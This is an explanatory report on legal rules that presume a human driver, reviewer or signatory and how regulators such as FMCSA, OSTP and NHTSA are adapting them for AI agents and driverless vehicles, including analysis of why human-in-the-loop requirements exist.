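# AI agents and legal rules that assume a human reviewer, operator or signatory

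## How legal rules come to assume a human

In the United States, a commercial truck driver who stops on a highway has ten minutes to set out warning devices. Section 392.22 of the federal motor carrier regulations imposes this duty, and J. J. Keller's *§392.22 Emergency signals; stopped commercial motor vehicles* (2026) reproduces the section with amendments up to February 2026. On an ordinary two-way road, the driver puts one device beside the truck and one about 100 feet away in each direction. The section gives these distances first in paces, then in feet. A companion rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lets the truck carry either three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (roadside flares).

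A driverless truck has nobody aboard to set out the warning triangles. Its software can switch on the hazard flashers, which the same section also requires, but flashers may not replace the triangles. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gave driverless trucks a five-year exemption that lets them use flashing beacons instead of triangles (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*).

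Many legal rules require a person to check a decision, operate a machine or sign a document. When an AI system does the work, there may be no such person, or that person may have nothing useful to do.

### An assumption nobody needed to write

Section 392.22 dates from 1972. Its drafters wrote "the driver" rather than "a human driver" because every driver was human then. The word identified both who had to set out the warning triangles and who had broken the rule if nobody did, and there was no reason to separate the two.

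Some rules go further and assume a human body. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, collect several. US aviation rules require anyone serving as a required pilot to have a pilot's certificate in their physical possession and to hold a medical certificate. The federal brake standard for light vehicles requires a foot control. Fruits and colleagues find the pilot rules sensible for people but absurd for software, which cannot have a medical examination. They are right about the wording, but the concern behind the medical certificate also applies to software, since it too can stop working in mid-flight.

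So an old rule's mention of a person is weak evidence that anybody preferred a person to a machine. Newer laws can be different. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and its drafters chose that requirement deliberately, with machines in mind. Anyone who wants to remove the human has to answer the reasons for that choice.

### Agents, rules and three ways to fail

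An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions in sequence, with little or no human approval of each one. Examples include software that drives a truck and a program that searches a bank's transactions and reports suspicious ones. A system has a human in the loop when a person must act or give approval before its decision takes effect.

A reviewer rule requires a human to check a decision. For example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that humans must review and file suspicious activity reports, which banks send to the government about possible money laundering. The Chamber also says that no regulation clearly permits or prohibits fully automated filing. This is hard to reconcile with its first claim, and banks may use human reviewers partly out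 of caution. An operator rule requires a human to run a machine, as the triangle and foot-brake rules do. A signatory rule requires a human to sign or certify something, such as an engineer who must sign a building plan.

When an agent takes over the work, a rule of any of these types can fail in three ways:

- Impossible compliance: the rule demands an act that only a human present could perform, and no human is present. The stopped driverless truck cannot put out its triangles.
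- Empty compliance: a human does what the rule says, but the act no longer serves the rule's purpose. A bank employee approves several hundred machine-written reports a day without reading them.
- Missing addressee: the rule's duty or penalty falls on a human role that nobody fills. A fine on "the driver" for running a red light reaches no one if the car has no driver.

A rule that companies cannot obey is the easiest problem to notice, because they will complain or apply for an exemption. A company has much less reason to tell a regulator that its employee clicks "approve" all day, or that a penalty no longer applies to anyone.

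AI agents already drive some trucks without a person on hand. In July 2026 Aurora, a US developer of self-driving trucks, was rolling out a new generation of driverless trucks for commercial freight (Lockridge, 2026). Its request for relief from the triangle rule, which the Federal Register (2026) announced that April, concerned "Level 4" trucks, which do all the driving within set conditions without needing a person to take over.

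### The White House request of September 2025

The US government took up the general problem in September 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. OSTP asked the public to name federal statutes, regulations, guidance and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, had directed OSTP to make the request.

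OSTP wrote that most federal regimes predate modern AI and often rest on assumptions about human-operated systems. It listed five, without claiming that the list was complete:

1. Decision-making and explainability. People make, document and explain decisions in ways that others can trace to a human actor.
2. Liability and accountability. Legal responsibility rests with human actors or with clearly identifiable decision points in an organisation.
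3. Human oversight and intervention. Rules prescribe human review, intervention or continuous supervision.
4. Data practices. Rules on collecting, keeping and sharing data take no account of the scale at which AI systems use and reuse it, or of how training works.
5. Testing, validation and certification. Approval procedures suit fixed products or services that humans deliver, and fit badly with systems that go on learning.

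The list covers more than its heading suggests. Data rules and product approvals can cause trouble for an AI developer even when a human operates every control. The entry on oversight also combines rules that take a human supervisor for granted with rules whose drafters considered the question and decided to require one. Calling both kinds assumptions makes the second kind look unintended.

OSTP then sorted the resulting barriers into five categories.

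| Category | What OSTP means by it | Remedy OSTP suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | Requirements such as mandatory human supervision do not fit how AI works, but flexible application could often still meet their goals | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes, conditional approvals, time-limited experimental authority |
| Structural incompatibility | Key legal concepts or procedures presuppose a human actor, for example a decision-maker whom a statute requires to be human | New legislation or comprehensive revision of the regulations, where no administrative flexibility exists |
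| Lack of clarity | Existing law plausibly covers AI, but nobody can tell what compliance would involve | Guidance, interpretive rules, sector standards, statements of enforcement priorities |
| Direct hindrance | Rules aim at AI itself, such as guidance that keeps federal workers from using it on office computers | OSTP names none |
| Organisational factors | Staff lack skills, or an agency does not know that it has the power to be flexible | OSTP asks respondents for ideas |

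For someone who has to repair a rule, the most important distinction is between mismatch and structural incompatibility. It depends on whether anyone has legal authority to waive the rule, and hardly at all on how deeply the rule assumes a person. The triangle rule requires a person to act physically, yet it counts as a mismatch because FMCSA can exempt trucks from it. A milder phrase in a statute, such as "the officer shall decide", may need an act of Congress to change if nobody has authority to waive it. The first thing to look for is therefore an exemption clause. Even an exemption is only a temporary fix, because the rule's wording stays the same and the problem returns when the exemption expires.

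Respondents did not always keep to the distinction. Fruits and colleagues attribute the problem to "regulatory mismatch" and in the next sentence call many of the same regulations "structurally incompatible" with AI. A reader who accepted the second label would ask Congress for changes that an agency could make alone.

### More protection or fewer obstacles

The request drew 793 comments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research centre in Washington, rejected the request's premise. In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, it grants that legislators and agencies made many of the relevant laws without considering AI, but calls this "an argument for more fulsome protections, not less." EPIC argues that automated systems already produce opaque, inaccurate or biased results in decisions about housing, jobs and public benefits, and that sometimes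 even their makers cannot explain them. It also argues that if the government later relaxes the law, this would be unfair to companies that spent money on compliance and would benefit competitors that ignored the law.

EPIC asked OSTP to withdraw the request. In *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025) also ask OSTP to withdraw it, and add that the American Council on Education used its response to stress human oversight in administrative processes.

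This objection applies most strongly to weakening reviewer rules. If the law gave a benefits claimant a person's judgement, the arrival of software that nobody can explain is a reason to keep the person. The objection is much weaker for the warning triangles, because approaching motorists need a visible warning, no matter who provides it. EPIC's comment does not distinguish the two situations or examine any particular rule that requires a human.

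Its complaint about OSTP's question seems better founded. OSTP asked what hinders AI. Empty compliance doesn't hinder anyone, and a penalty that reaches no one, if anything, benefits the company that escapes it. Respondents could still mention such failures, but the question gave them little reason to. The list of comments is long, but it is a poor guide to how often rules fail in these two ways.

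Fruits and colleagues make the opposing case, which they call "strategic forbearance". They want agencies to apply existing technology-neutral laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and to hold off on prescriptive AI rules until more evidence is available. Their argument relies on option value, the economic idea that waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and its effects are uncertain, because one may learn something before deciding.

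Fruits and colleagues cite the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as their precedent. By their account, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators still needed licences, had to disclose the risks in writing and obtain each participant's informed consent, and remained liable for damages. Fruits and colleagues credit this arrangement with the industry's growth and with giving the FAA enough flight data to write evidence-based standards.

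The analogy works better for new rules than for old ones. In 2004 Congress declined to add protections for passengers who would sign a consent form, and the FAA kept its power to enforce safety standards for the general public. Removing a human reviewer or a roadside warning takes away an existing protection, mostly from people who have not signed a consent form. Option value may then favour keeping the rule while data are collected. The three are more cautious in their practical proposals than in their theory, though. They propose a systematic audit of rules with human-centred assumptions, and waivers and pilot programmes to gather evidence before moving to performance-based standards. A waiver that expires preserves the option of returning to the old rule.

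The Chamber wants more specific relief. It asks regulators to allow carefully controlled AI decisions on suspicious activity reports, and to drop requirements for manual controls in vehicles that need no human driver. It writes that agencies can already grant waivers but rarely do so for AI. TechNet, an association of technology executives, proposes a formal review process in its response, *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OSTP would run the process with the White House budget office, to find and review rules written for "static, human-operated systems". TechNet believes that the goal of such a rule is often achievable, and that the obstacle is a requirement that a human perform a step a machine could easily do.

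That is a fair description of the triangle rule, but not of everything on the industry lists. Both the Chamber and Fruits and colleagues cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Chamber objects that the act's duty to give specific reasons for an adverse credit decision limits the use of complex models. But a lender can owe a rejected applicant reasons whether a person or a program made the decision. The Chamber says its proposed "explainability safe harbor" would still meet the act's transparency requirements. Even so, the dispute is about how much explanation the applicant gets, and EPIC's suspicion of the exercise is easier to share here than with a driverless truck.

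### What has followed

The request has produced few visible results. In January 2026 OSTP's director, Kratsios, told a House subcommittee that his office was using it to work with industry and the public on relieving "undue regulatory burdens", but he did not name any rule (Kratsios 2026, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*). At the same hearing he favoured regulating AI sector by sector rather than through a single set of rules, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*.

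In July, Kratsios's report to the president, *Science* (2026), recommended regulatory sandboxes where existing rules do not fit new technologies. A sandbox lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules suspended, and the resulting evidence helps the regulator write better rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would give OSTP a part in such a scheme, as Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (2025) noted soon after Cruz proposed it. TechNet backs the bill, but the Center for American Progress argues in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026) that it uses innovation as a pretext for broad federal deregulation.

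The fullest public accounting is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It credits OSTP's request with starting the promised review of regulations. The next steps it describes are a December 2025 executive order on identifying state AI policies to challenge and a Justice Department task force to litigate against them. The audit names no federal rule that an agency changed because of the request, but it covers only the public record, so an agency may have acted on a comment without announcing it. The beacon exemption for driverless trucks began with Aurora's application to FMCSA rather than OSTP's request.

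## Finding the assumed human in the text of a rule

The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are the best place to learn how to find rules that assume a human. They set minimum requirements a vehicle must meet before its manufacturer may sell it. Government researchers have searched them twice for requirements that assume a human driver, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, is now amending several. Readers can therefore compare what the searches found with what the regulator is doing about it.

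NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2018) sets out a few assumptions behind most of the federal motor vehicle safety standards: the driver is human, sits in the left front seat, and needs to reach certain controls and see certain displays. NHTSA also mentions a more basic assumption, that somebody is in the vehicle. This may not hold for a driverless delivery van, which may carry only parcels.

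### Six clues

In its 2016 *Review of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) for Automated Vehicles*, the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, searched the standards for direct and indirect references to a driver. Most of the clues below come from its findings and NHTSA's 2018 list.

- A named actor, as in "the driver shall". Read the definition before anything else. The standards define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", so a car with no steering wheel has no driver, however well its software drives.
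- A body part or a control. No. 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", a sentence that Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) picked out as the obvious candidate for change.
- A sense. No. 102 requires a display of the selected gear "in view of the driver", as NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains. Hearing counts too: the standards for platform lifts require sounds that alert the person operating the lift.
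- A place. According to NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must fix a placard about tyres and loads to the "driver's side". The information is useful whoever drives, but its location depends on a driver.
- A test that needs a person. Human test drivers perform the braking manoeuvres on a track. For No. 126, on electronic stability control, a machine does the steering, but it works by turning the steering wheel.
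- A licence or penalty that only a person can hold or suffer. The FMVSS contain little of this because they bind manufacturers. The federal motor carrier regulations contain much more, since they require truck drivers to hold commercial licences and take drug tests. Volpe reviewed those regulations separately, and Land Line's *Report reveals regulatory barriers for commercial vehicle automated system* describes how it applied them to three types of automated truck, according to how much each still relied on a person.

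A word search will find most rules that assume a human, but it will miss some that don't mention one. For example, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 104 requires a power-driven windshield wiping system. That duty can be stated without mentioning a driver, but it exists because a person has to see the road. So the auditor also has to ask who benefits from each requirement, and whether that person would still be there.

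Wording that assumes a human does not always cause a problem. NHTSA wrote in 2018 that nothing in the federal vehicle safety standards prohibits an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without an attentive human driver. A car with an ADS, a steering wheel, pedals and ordinary seats can pass the same tests as any other car. Compliance problems arise when the manufacturer removes the controls.

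Test procedures raise a further legal difficulty. A car with no brake pedal might stop in time, but nobody could run the official test on it if the test requires pressing the pedal. In 2016 NHTSA told Google in a letter that a manufacturer could not validly certify a vehicle that was incapable of undergoing the tests. NHTSA later criticised the letter for reaching this view "without substantive discussion" and for imposing major design restrictions. On the 2016 view, every reference to a steering wheel in a test procedure is in effect a requirement to have one. If the procedures only describe how the agency will check a vehicle, the same reference is just an inconvenience for the agency. An auditor should therefore list test clauses separately from duties and find out which view the regulator currently takes.

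### What the two reviews did

Besides searching for references to a driver, Volpe's team created 13 automated vehicle concepts, from cars with limited automation to driverless vehicles with unusual cabins, and checked the standards against each one. This second scan shows where the wording causes problems, because a clause that doesn't affect one design can rule out another.

The Volpe review flagged only two standards as possible obstacles for automated vehicles that stay close to a conventional layout: No. 114, on theft protection and rollaway prevention, and No. 135. It flagged many more for vehicles without manual controls, including the standards on controls and displays, rear visibility and crash protection. Volpe called the review preliminary and deliberately included anything that might need discussion, so its list overstates the number of real barriers.

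NHTSA then commissioned a longer study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which began in September 2017 and produced four volumes. According to slides NHTSA (2019) showed at an engineering conference, the researchers' early method was to sort provisions by the kind of rewording they needed, analyse both the legal text and the test procedures, and send the results to outside experts. The final volume, *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues, 2025), calls the product a "technical translation", a rewording meant to keep the same engineering performance and rigour while dropping restrictions that depend on manual controls.

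The lists in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* of December 2025 show that the project evaluated 63 standards, plus a set of general provisions that includes the definitions. NHTSA gives the number of standards as 81, which is the sum of the 12, 18, 28 and 23 items in the four volumes. That total counts many standards more than once, because later volumes return to standards from earlier ones. No. 219, on intrusion into the windshield area, appears in three volumes.

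Stowe and colleagues concluded that simple clarifications of the wording could deal with most of the crash-avoidance standards they covered. They were less sure about platform lifts. They proposed letting the ADS operate the lift while a human supervises, and said the sound and visibility requirements might need more research. Most of the crash standards they checked posed little or no difficulty for fixed, rear-facing front seats. The exceptions were No. 201, on interior impacts, and No. 214, on side impacts.

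These findings have two weaknesses. Most of the outside participants came from industry, as the volume discloses. The volume also defines a "regulatory barrier" as always unintended and unnecessary, but some clauses that obstruct a new design are there for a good reason, so the auditor should judge each clause separately. At this stage, "refers to a human" would be a safer label because it doesn't imply that a clause is unnecessary.

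An audit also goes out of date. The final volume's draft is from March 2023, and none of the four volumes lists No. 127, the automatic emergency braking standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024. In a December 2025 notice, NHTSA asked the public for new vehicle concepts and for issues that have emerged since the research.

### The brake standard, clause by clause

An auditor has to examine each requirement in a rule separately, because one rule can contain different kinds. No. 135, for example, combines a performance standard, which prescribes a measurable result, with design standards, which prescribe how to achieve it.

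The result is a stopping distance. In the basic test with cold brakes, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. For vehicles that cannot reach that test speed, the limit is

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

where S is the distance in metres and V the initial speed in km/h. The first term allows about a third of a second of travel while the brakes take hold. The second corresponds to a steady deceleration of roughly 6.4 metres per second squared. The limits also appear in Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 135, Revision 4, Light Vehicle Brake Systems* (2025), which follows the US text. Nothing in the formula depends on who or what applies the brakes.

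The surrounding clauses assume a human driver. The test driver must press the pedal with a force between 65 and 500 newtons. The service brake must have a foot control, the parking brake must have a hand or foot control, and the warning light must be in the driver's view.

A manufacturer of driverless cars can meet all these requirements by fitting a pedal that nobody is meant to use. The pedal would not serve the rules' purpose, and it may do harm. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a passenger could press it by accident and override the ADS.

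On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to its brake standards for autonomous vehicles that would separate the required result from the means of achieving it. The table follows Sidley's account and Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

| Provision of No. 135 | Current rule | Proposal for vehicles without manual driving controls |
|---|---|---|
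| Stopping distance | Fixed limits, measured from the moment force reaches the pedal | Same limits, measured from the moment the ADS sends the electronic brake command |
| Service brake | Foot control | On-board systems must apply it; they may not rely on commands from outside the vehicle |
| Parking brake control | Hand or foot control | On-board systems must apply it |
| Brake input during tests | Pedal force within set limits | The manufacturer's own specification for the brake input |
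| Brake warning light | In clear view of the driver | In clear view of every designated seat |
| Light showing that the parking brake is on | Required | Not required, because the ADS monitors the brake |
| Parking brake's holding power | Five minutes on a 20% slope, held by mechanical means | No change |

The stopping distances are unchanged, but their definition had to be edited because the old one started the measurement when a pedal was pressed. NHTSA regards the old and new starting points as equivalent. A performance standard's method of measurement may therefore depend on a human even if the required figure does not appear to.

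The pedal force limits are harder to translate. They make tests comparable, and the upper limit also means that an ordinary person can press hard enough to stop the car. An electronic command needs no such limit, but NHTSA's replacement gives the manufacturer more control over its own test.

NHTSA kept the warning light requirement but changed who must see the light. It tentatively concluded that passengers need to know about a brake fault so they can decide whether and how to use the vehicle, and it asked whether a phone notification might work better than a light. No. 102 contains nearly the same clue, a display in view of the driver, but there NHTSA proposes to drop the display because a passenger gains nothing from knowing which gear the car is in. Such a clue therefore helps locate a clause that assumes a human driver, but it doesn't settle whether to adapt the requirement or drop it.

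The proposal would also let any vehicle use a parking brake that does not work by friction, a change that has little to do with automation. The friction requirement came from an older standard, written when the parking brake might have to serve as an emergency brake. Line-by-line audits tend to turn up outdated requirements like this.

Researchers had to work out how to run the tests without a pedal. NHTSA (2019) had considered several methods, including normal driving by the ADS, a pre-programmed test mode, external control by a tester, and simulation. Stowe and colleagues tried braking both with a human using substitute controls and with a scripted program. They tested on Virginia Tech's own vehicle and then with three industry partners, and introduced faults such as a failed primary brake unit. Earlier work in the series had found that such a test also needs evidence that the car can hold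 its course during emergency braking, because the human test driver had been steering as well as braking.

### The other 2026 proposals

All of the current proposals depend on the term "manually operated driving controls," which NHTSA (2022) defined when it revised its crash-protection standards. It means controls that an occupant can use for sustained, real-time steering or control of speed, whether or not anyone is using them. Because the term is already defined, an exception can be very short. The one for No. 102 adds nine words to an existing sentence: "or in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls." A car that has both an ADS and a steering wheel is not exempt.

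NHTSA (2026) proposes to exclude such vehicles entirely from Nos. 103 and 104, which cover clearing the windshield. It would instead amend No. 110 so that, where a vehicle has no driver's side, the manufacturer may put the placard on the left or ask NHTSA to approve another location.

| Standard | Subject | Repair | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 102 | Gear display | Exception from one clause | Proposed 16 March 2026; comments closed 15 April |
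| Nos. 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting, wiping and washing | Exception from the whole standard | Proposed 16 March 2026; comments closed 15 April |
| No. 110 | Tyre placard | "Left side" in place of "driver's side" | Proposed 1 April 2026; comments closed 1 May |
| No. 135 | Light vehicle brakes | New controls, definitions and tests; same stopping distances | Proposed 26 June 2026; comments closed 26 August |
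| No. 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Not yet known | On the department's Spring 2025 agenda; no proposal by early summer 2026 |

The closing date for No. 135 includes a 30-day extension that NHTSA (2026) granted at a law firm's request. None of these proposals is among the 14 final rules that the agency published on 3 June 2026. Those rules removed obsolete text from the standards and related regulations (Covington, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026).

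NHTSA's announcement of the brake proposal, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, suggested that exemptions for individual vehicles may become unnecessary once the updates are complete. NHTSA has so far proposed changes to five standards, and completing the updates will require changes to more. Sidley lists No. 101 (controls and displays) and No. 111 (mirrors and backup cameras) as candidates for later amendment, and No. 108 is still outstanding.

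### Amending each standard or overriding them all

This approach is slow. NHTSA asked the public about barriers in January 2018 and proposed its first fixes to the gear-display and windshield standards eight years later. Part of the delay comes from the law, which requires each amended standard to be objective and practicable and to meet the need for safety. A new test procedure therefore often needs research first.

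The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress on automated vehicles, would use a single override instead of separate amendments. Congress can act without the findings that NHTSA must make, and an override would also cover clauses that no auditor has noticed. Its effect would depend heavily on how Congress worded it, and the five proposed amendments are a good way to test possible wordings.

An override that switched off every provision that presupposes a human driver would work for gear displays and windshield wipers. But passengers would lose the brake warning that NHTSA wants them to have, and the tyre placard requirement might lapse too, because it places the placard on the driver's side. An override could instead treat the ADS as the driver. The brake warning would then have to be in clear view of a computer, and the car would still need a foot control, which the ADS could not operate by foot.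 Neither override provides a way to test stability control in a car without a steering wheel.

Standard-by-standard amendment therefore produces better rules, at least where a clause protects someone besides the driver, but an override better covers the clauses that NHTSA has not yet amended. The two could work together if the override applied only until the agency amended the relevant standard, and if it did not affect any requirement that also serves passengers or other road users.

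### What the text never mentions

Even a perfect audit of a rule's text finds only the human functions that somebody wrote down. Drivers, for example, do many things that no vehicle standard mentions, because nobody needed to require them.

Braking is the clearest example. No. 135 measures stopping distance from the moment force reaches the pedal, after the driver has seen a child in the road and decided to stop. The proposed version measures it from the moment the ADS issues its command, which is also after the decision. A driverless car could therefore pass every brake test and still fail to brake for the child. NHTSA acknowledges that its proposal does not address whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario", and says it is developing separate requirements for driving performance.

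Passengers also lose the ability to ask a driver to stop. In a footnote, NHTSA takes no position on how a passenger should be able to direct the car to stop, or how the ADS should respond. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash Innovation by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* criticises the agency for removing the pedal without first addressing such problems. The criticism is fair about the timing. The old rule didn't give passengers a brake, but it guaranteed a control inside the car that could stop it.

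The windshield proposal shows two more tasks that the rules leave to a human driver without saying so. A driver who cannot see will clean the glass, and a driver who sees a cyclist coming will warn a passenger not to open the door. NHTSA expects manufacturers to keep the sensors clear and give occupants a safe way out, but it puts neither duty into the amended standards. It relies instead on its power over safety defects, which lets it investigate vehicles and oversee recalls. That power is broad, but it doesn't give designers a measurable target in advance.

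Replacing a part can also create a risk that the old rule did not need to cover. Chemical Facility Security News wanted the new brake standard to address cybersecurity, since electronic commands now apply the brakes instead of a pedal, though it did not expect NHTSA to do so. The ban on relying on outside commands helps only a little, because an attacker might still reach the on-board system.

Driverless cars have revealed other gaps. Transport Topics (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA's administrator has also asked developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews. State traffic law requires drivers to stop for school buses, but the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards do not address a vehicle's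 ability to drive itself.

If no rule requires a task that drivers perform, removing the driver removes the task too, and searching the rulebook won't reveal the loss. An auditor can catch some of these gaps by listing everything a driver does on an ordinary trip, including before departure and after a breakdown, and looking for the rule behind each task, as well as reading the rules themselves. Incident reports and interviews with drivers will add tasks that the auditor forgot.

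## Deciding what the human was there to do

A person at the wheel of an automated truck might be there to correct the software's mistakes, to preserve a driving job, or to take the blame after a crash. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use this example to argue that lawmakers who require a human should state what the human is for. Anyone who wants to remove the person has to work out the same thing. Better software could replace someone who corrects mistakes, but it wouldn't preserve the driver's job or give a crash victim someone to sue.

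Old rules rarely specify what the human was there to do. According to Crootof and colleagues, even policymakers who deliberately add a human seldom explain that person's role. The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms and take no side on which decisions need a person, so people on either side of that argument can use their list of roles.

### Nine reasons for having a person

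Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles and say there may be others.

- Correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Auditors later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The error rate was 44% where a human had reviewed the case. This role also includes correcting bias and adjusting a general recommendation to an unusual case, as when a doctor knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions.
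- Coping with emergencies. A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive.
- Giving reasons. A judge explains the length of a sentence, so that the prisoner can accept it or contest it.
- Respecting the person affected. EU law restricts fully automated decisions partly out of concern that they reduce a person to a set of data.
- Bearing responsibility. A doctor who consults diagnostic software but makes the final decision answers for that decision.
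- Slowing things down. A regulator could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a human to approve each trade.
- Showing that somebody has done something. The human is a symbol of caution, whether or not they achieve anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop have this role.
- Protecting jobs. A rule that keeps human truckers driving protects their employment, possibly at the cost of more accidents.
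- Connecting people to the system. A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result.

One person often fills several of these roles. A signature can do so too, which makes it hard to replace.

Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its decision, but doesn't need the power to change that decision. Someone who takes the blame only has to be present. A drafter can therefore compare the powers a rule gives the human with the role the rule's defenders claim for them. A bank employee who approves 400 machine-written reports in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so it is hard to believe that the employee is there to correct errors.

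Professionals who want to protect their jobs often say they are needed to catch mistakes, and sometimes they are right. But if the aim is to catch mistakes, the regulator could also require a more accurate machine. Crootof and colleagues want the aims of protecting jobs and catching mistakes stated separately so that people can debate that option.

They also warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering shorthand for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to do what an algorithm does badly and assume that the strengths of the two will add up. Automation changes the human's job, often into watching a screen for long periods, which people do poorly. Whether reviewers catch errors therefore needs to be measured rather than assumed.

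### The human who takes the blame

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the safety features Volvo had built into the car, including automatic braking, were off whenever Uber's software was driving.

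*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the case to illustrate how blame settles on a person who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. The Uber driver bore some blame, because she had been looking down before the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

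Aviation law shows how rules can produce this result. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a confusing handover then causes an accident, the autopilot has by definition worked correctly, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

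Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Press reports blamed the computer, and victims sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the cause by the time the accidents became public. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which the operator appears to have had a chance to intervene.

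Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not claim that companies always plan this outcome. Crootof and colleagues write that US judges regularly hold a nearby human liable for accidents involving robots. They also describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. A confusing navigation system had let crew members transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

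If a fine on "the driver" applies to nobody, the easiest fix for a drafter is to name whichever employee is closest to the machine, but this could create a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues suggest a better test, under which a person can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Where no individual has all four, the duty should fall on the company. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise urges lawmakers in the UK and EU to assign responsibility according to how each arrangement works, and to avoid "scapegoating" people for failures they could not control.

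### Limits that came from the cost of labour

A human can also limit what an organisation does just by being slow and expensive. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, gives the example of court records, which often contain social security numbers and financial details. Anyone could read them, but only by visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the files and going through thousands of pages by hand. Few people bothered, so the information stayed fairly private without any law to protect it. Searchable online records removed that protection, although no legislature had voted to remove it.

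Surden calls this kind of barrier a "latent structural constraint", meaning a burden that arises from the current state of technology and makes some conduct too difficult to be common. A fence is also a structural constraint, but it is built to be one. The effort of searching paper files was never designed as a constraint, so nobody was monitoring it when it disappeared.

Reviewer rules often create the same kind of limit. Suppose a statute lets an agency demand someone's bank records after an officer has reviewed the file. If a review takes 20 minutes, one officer can issue at most 24 demands in an eight-hour day, or about 5,300 in a year of 220 working days, although the statute itself sets no limit. If the drafter replaces "an officer" with "an officer or automated system", the agency could issue millions, even if the software judges each file as well as the officer did.

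Surden advises asking, preferably before the new technology spreads, whether the effort it removes was protecting an interest that would otherwise have needed a law. Sometimes it wasn't. For instance, slow searches of court records also hindered journalists and historians. A new rule can protect an interest more precisely than the effort did. In the bank records example, Congress could cap the number of demands or charge the agency for each one, without making an officer spend 20 minutes on a file.

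### When the human decision is the point

A human is only a means to a result if nobody would have a legitimate complaint when a substitute achieved that result at least as reliably. A driver who has to set out warning triangles is only a means, because other motorists lose nothing if a beacon warns them in time. But a defendant convicted by a perfectly accurate machine would still have a legitimate complaint, because they would not have had a trial by jury.

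Respect for the person affected may or may not require a human. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a weaker argument, that a human listens to the person's circumstances or lets them contest the decision, from a stronger one, that being judged by a human is itself a form of respect. Other procedures might let the person be heard or contest the decision, but if the stronger argument is right, only a human can provide that form of respect.

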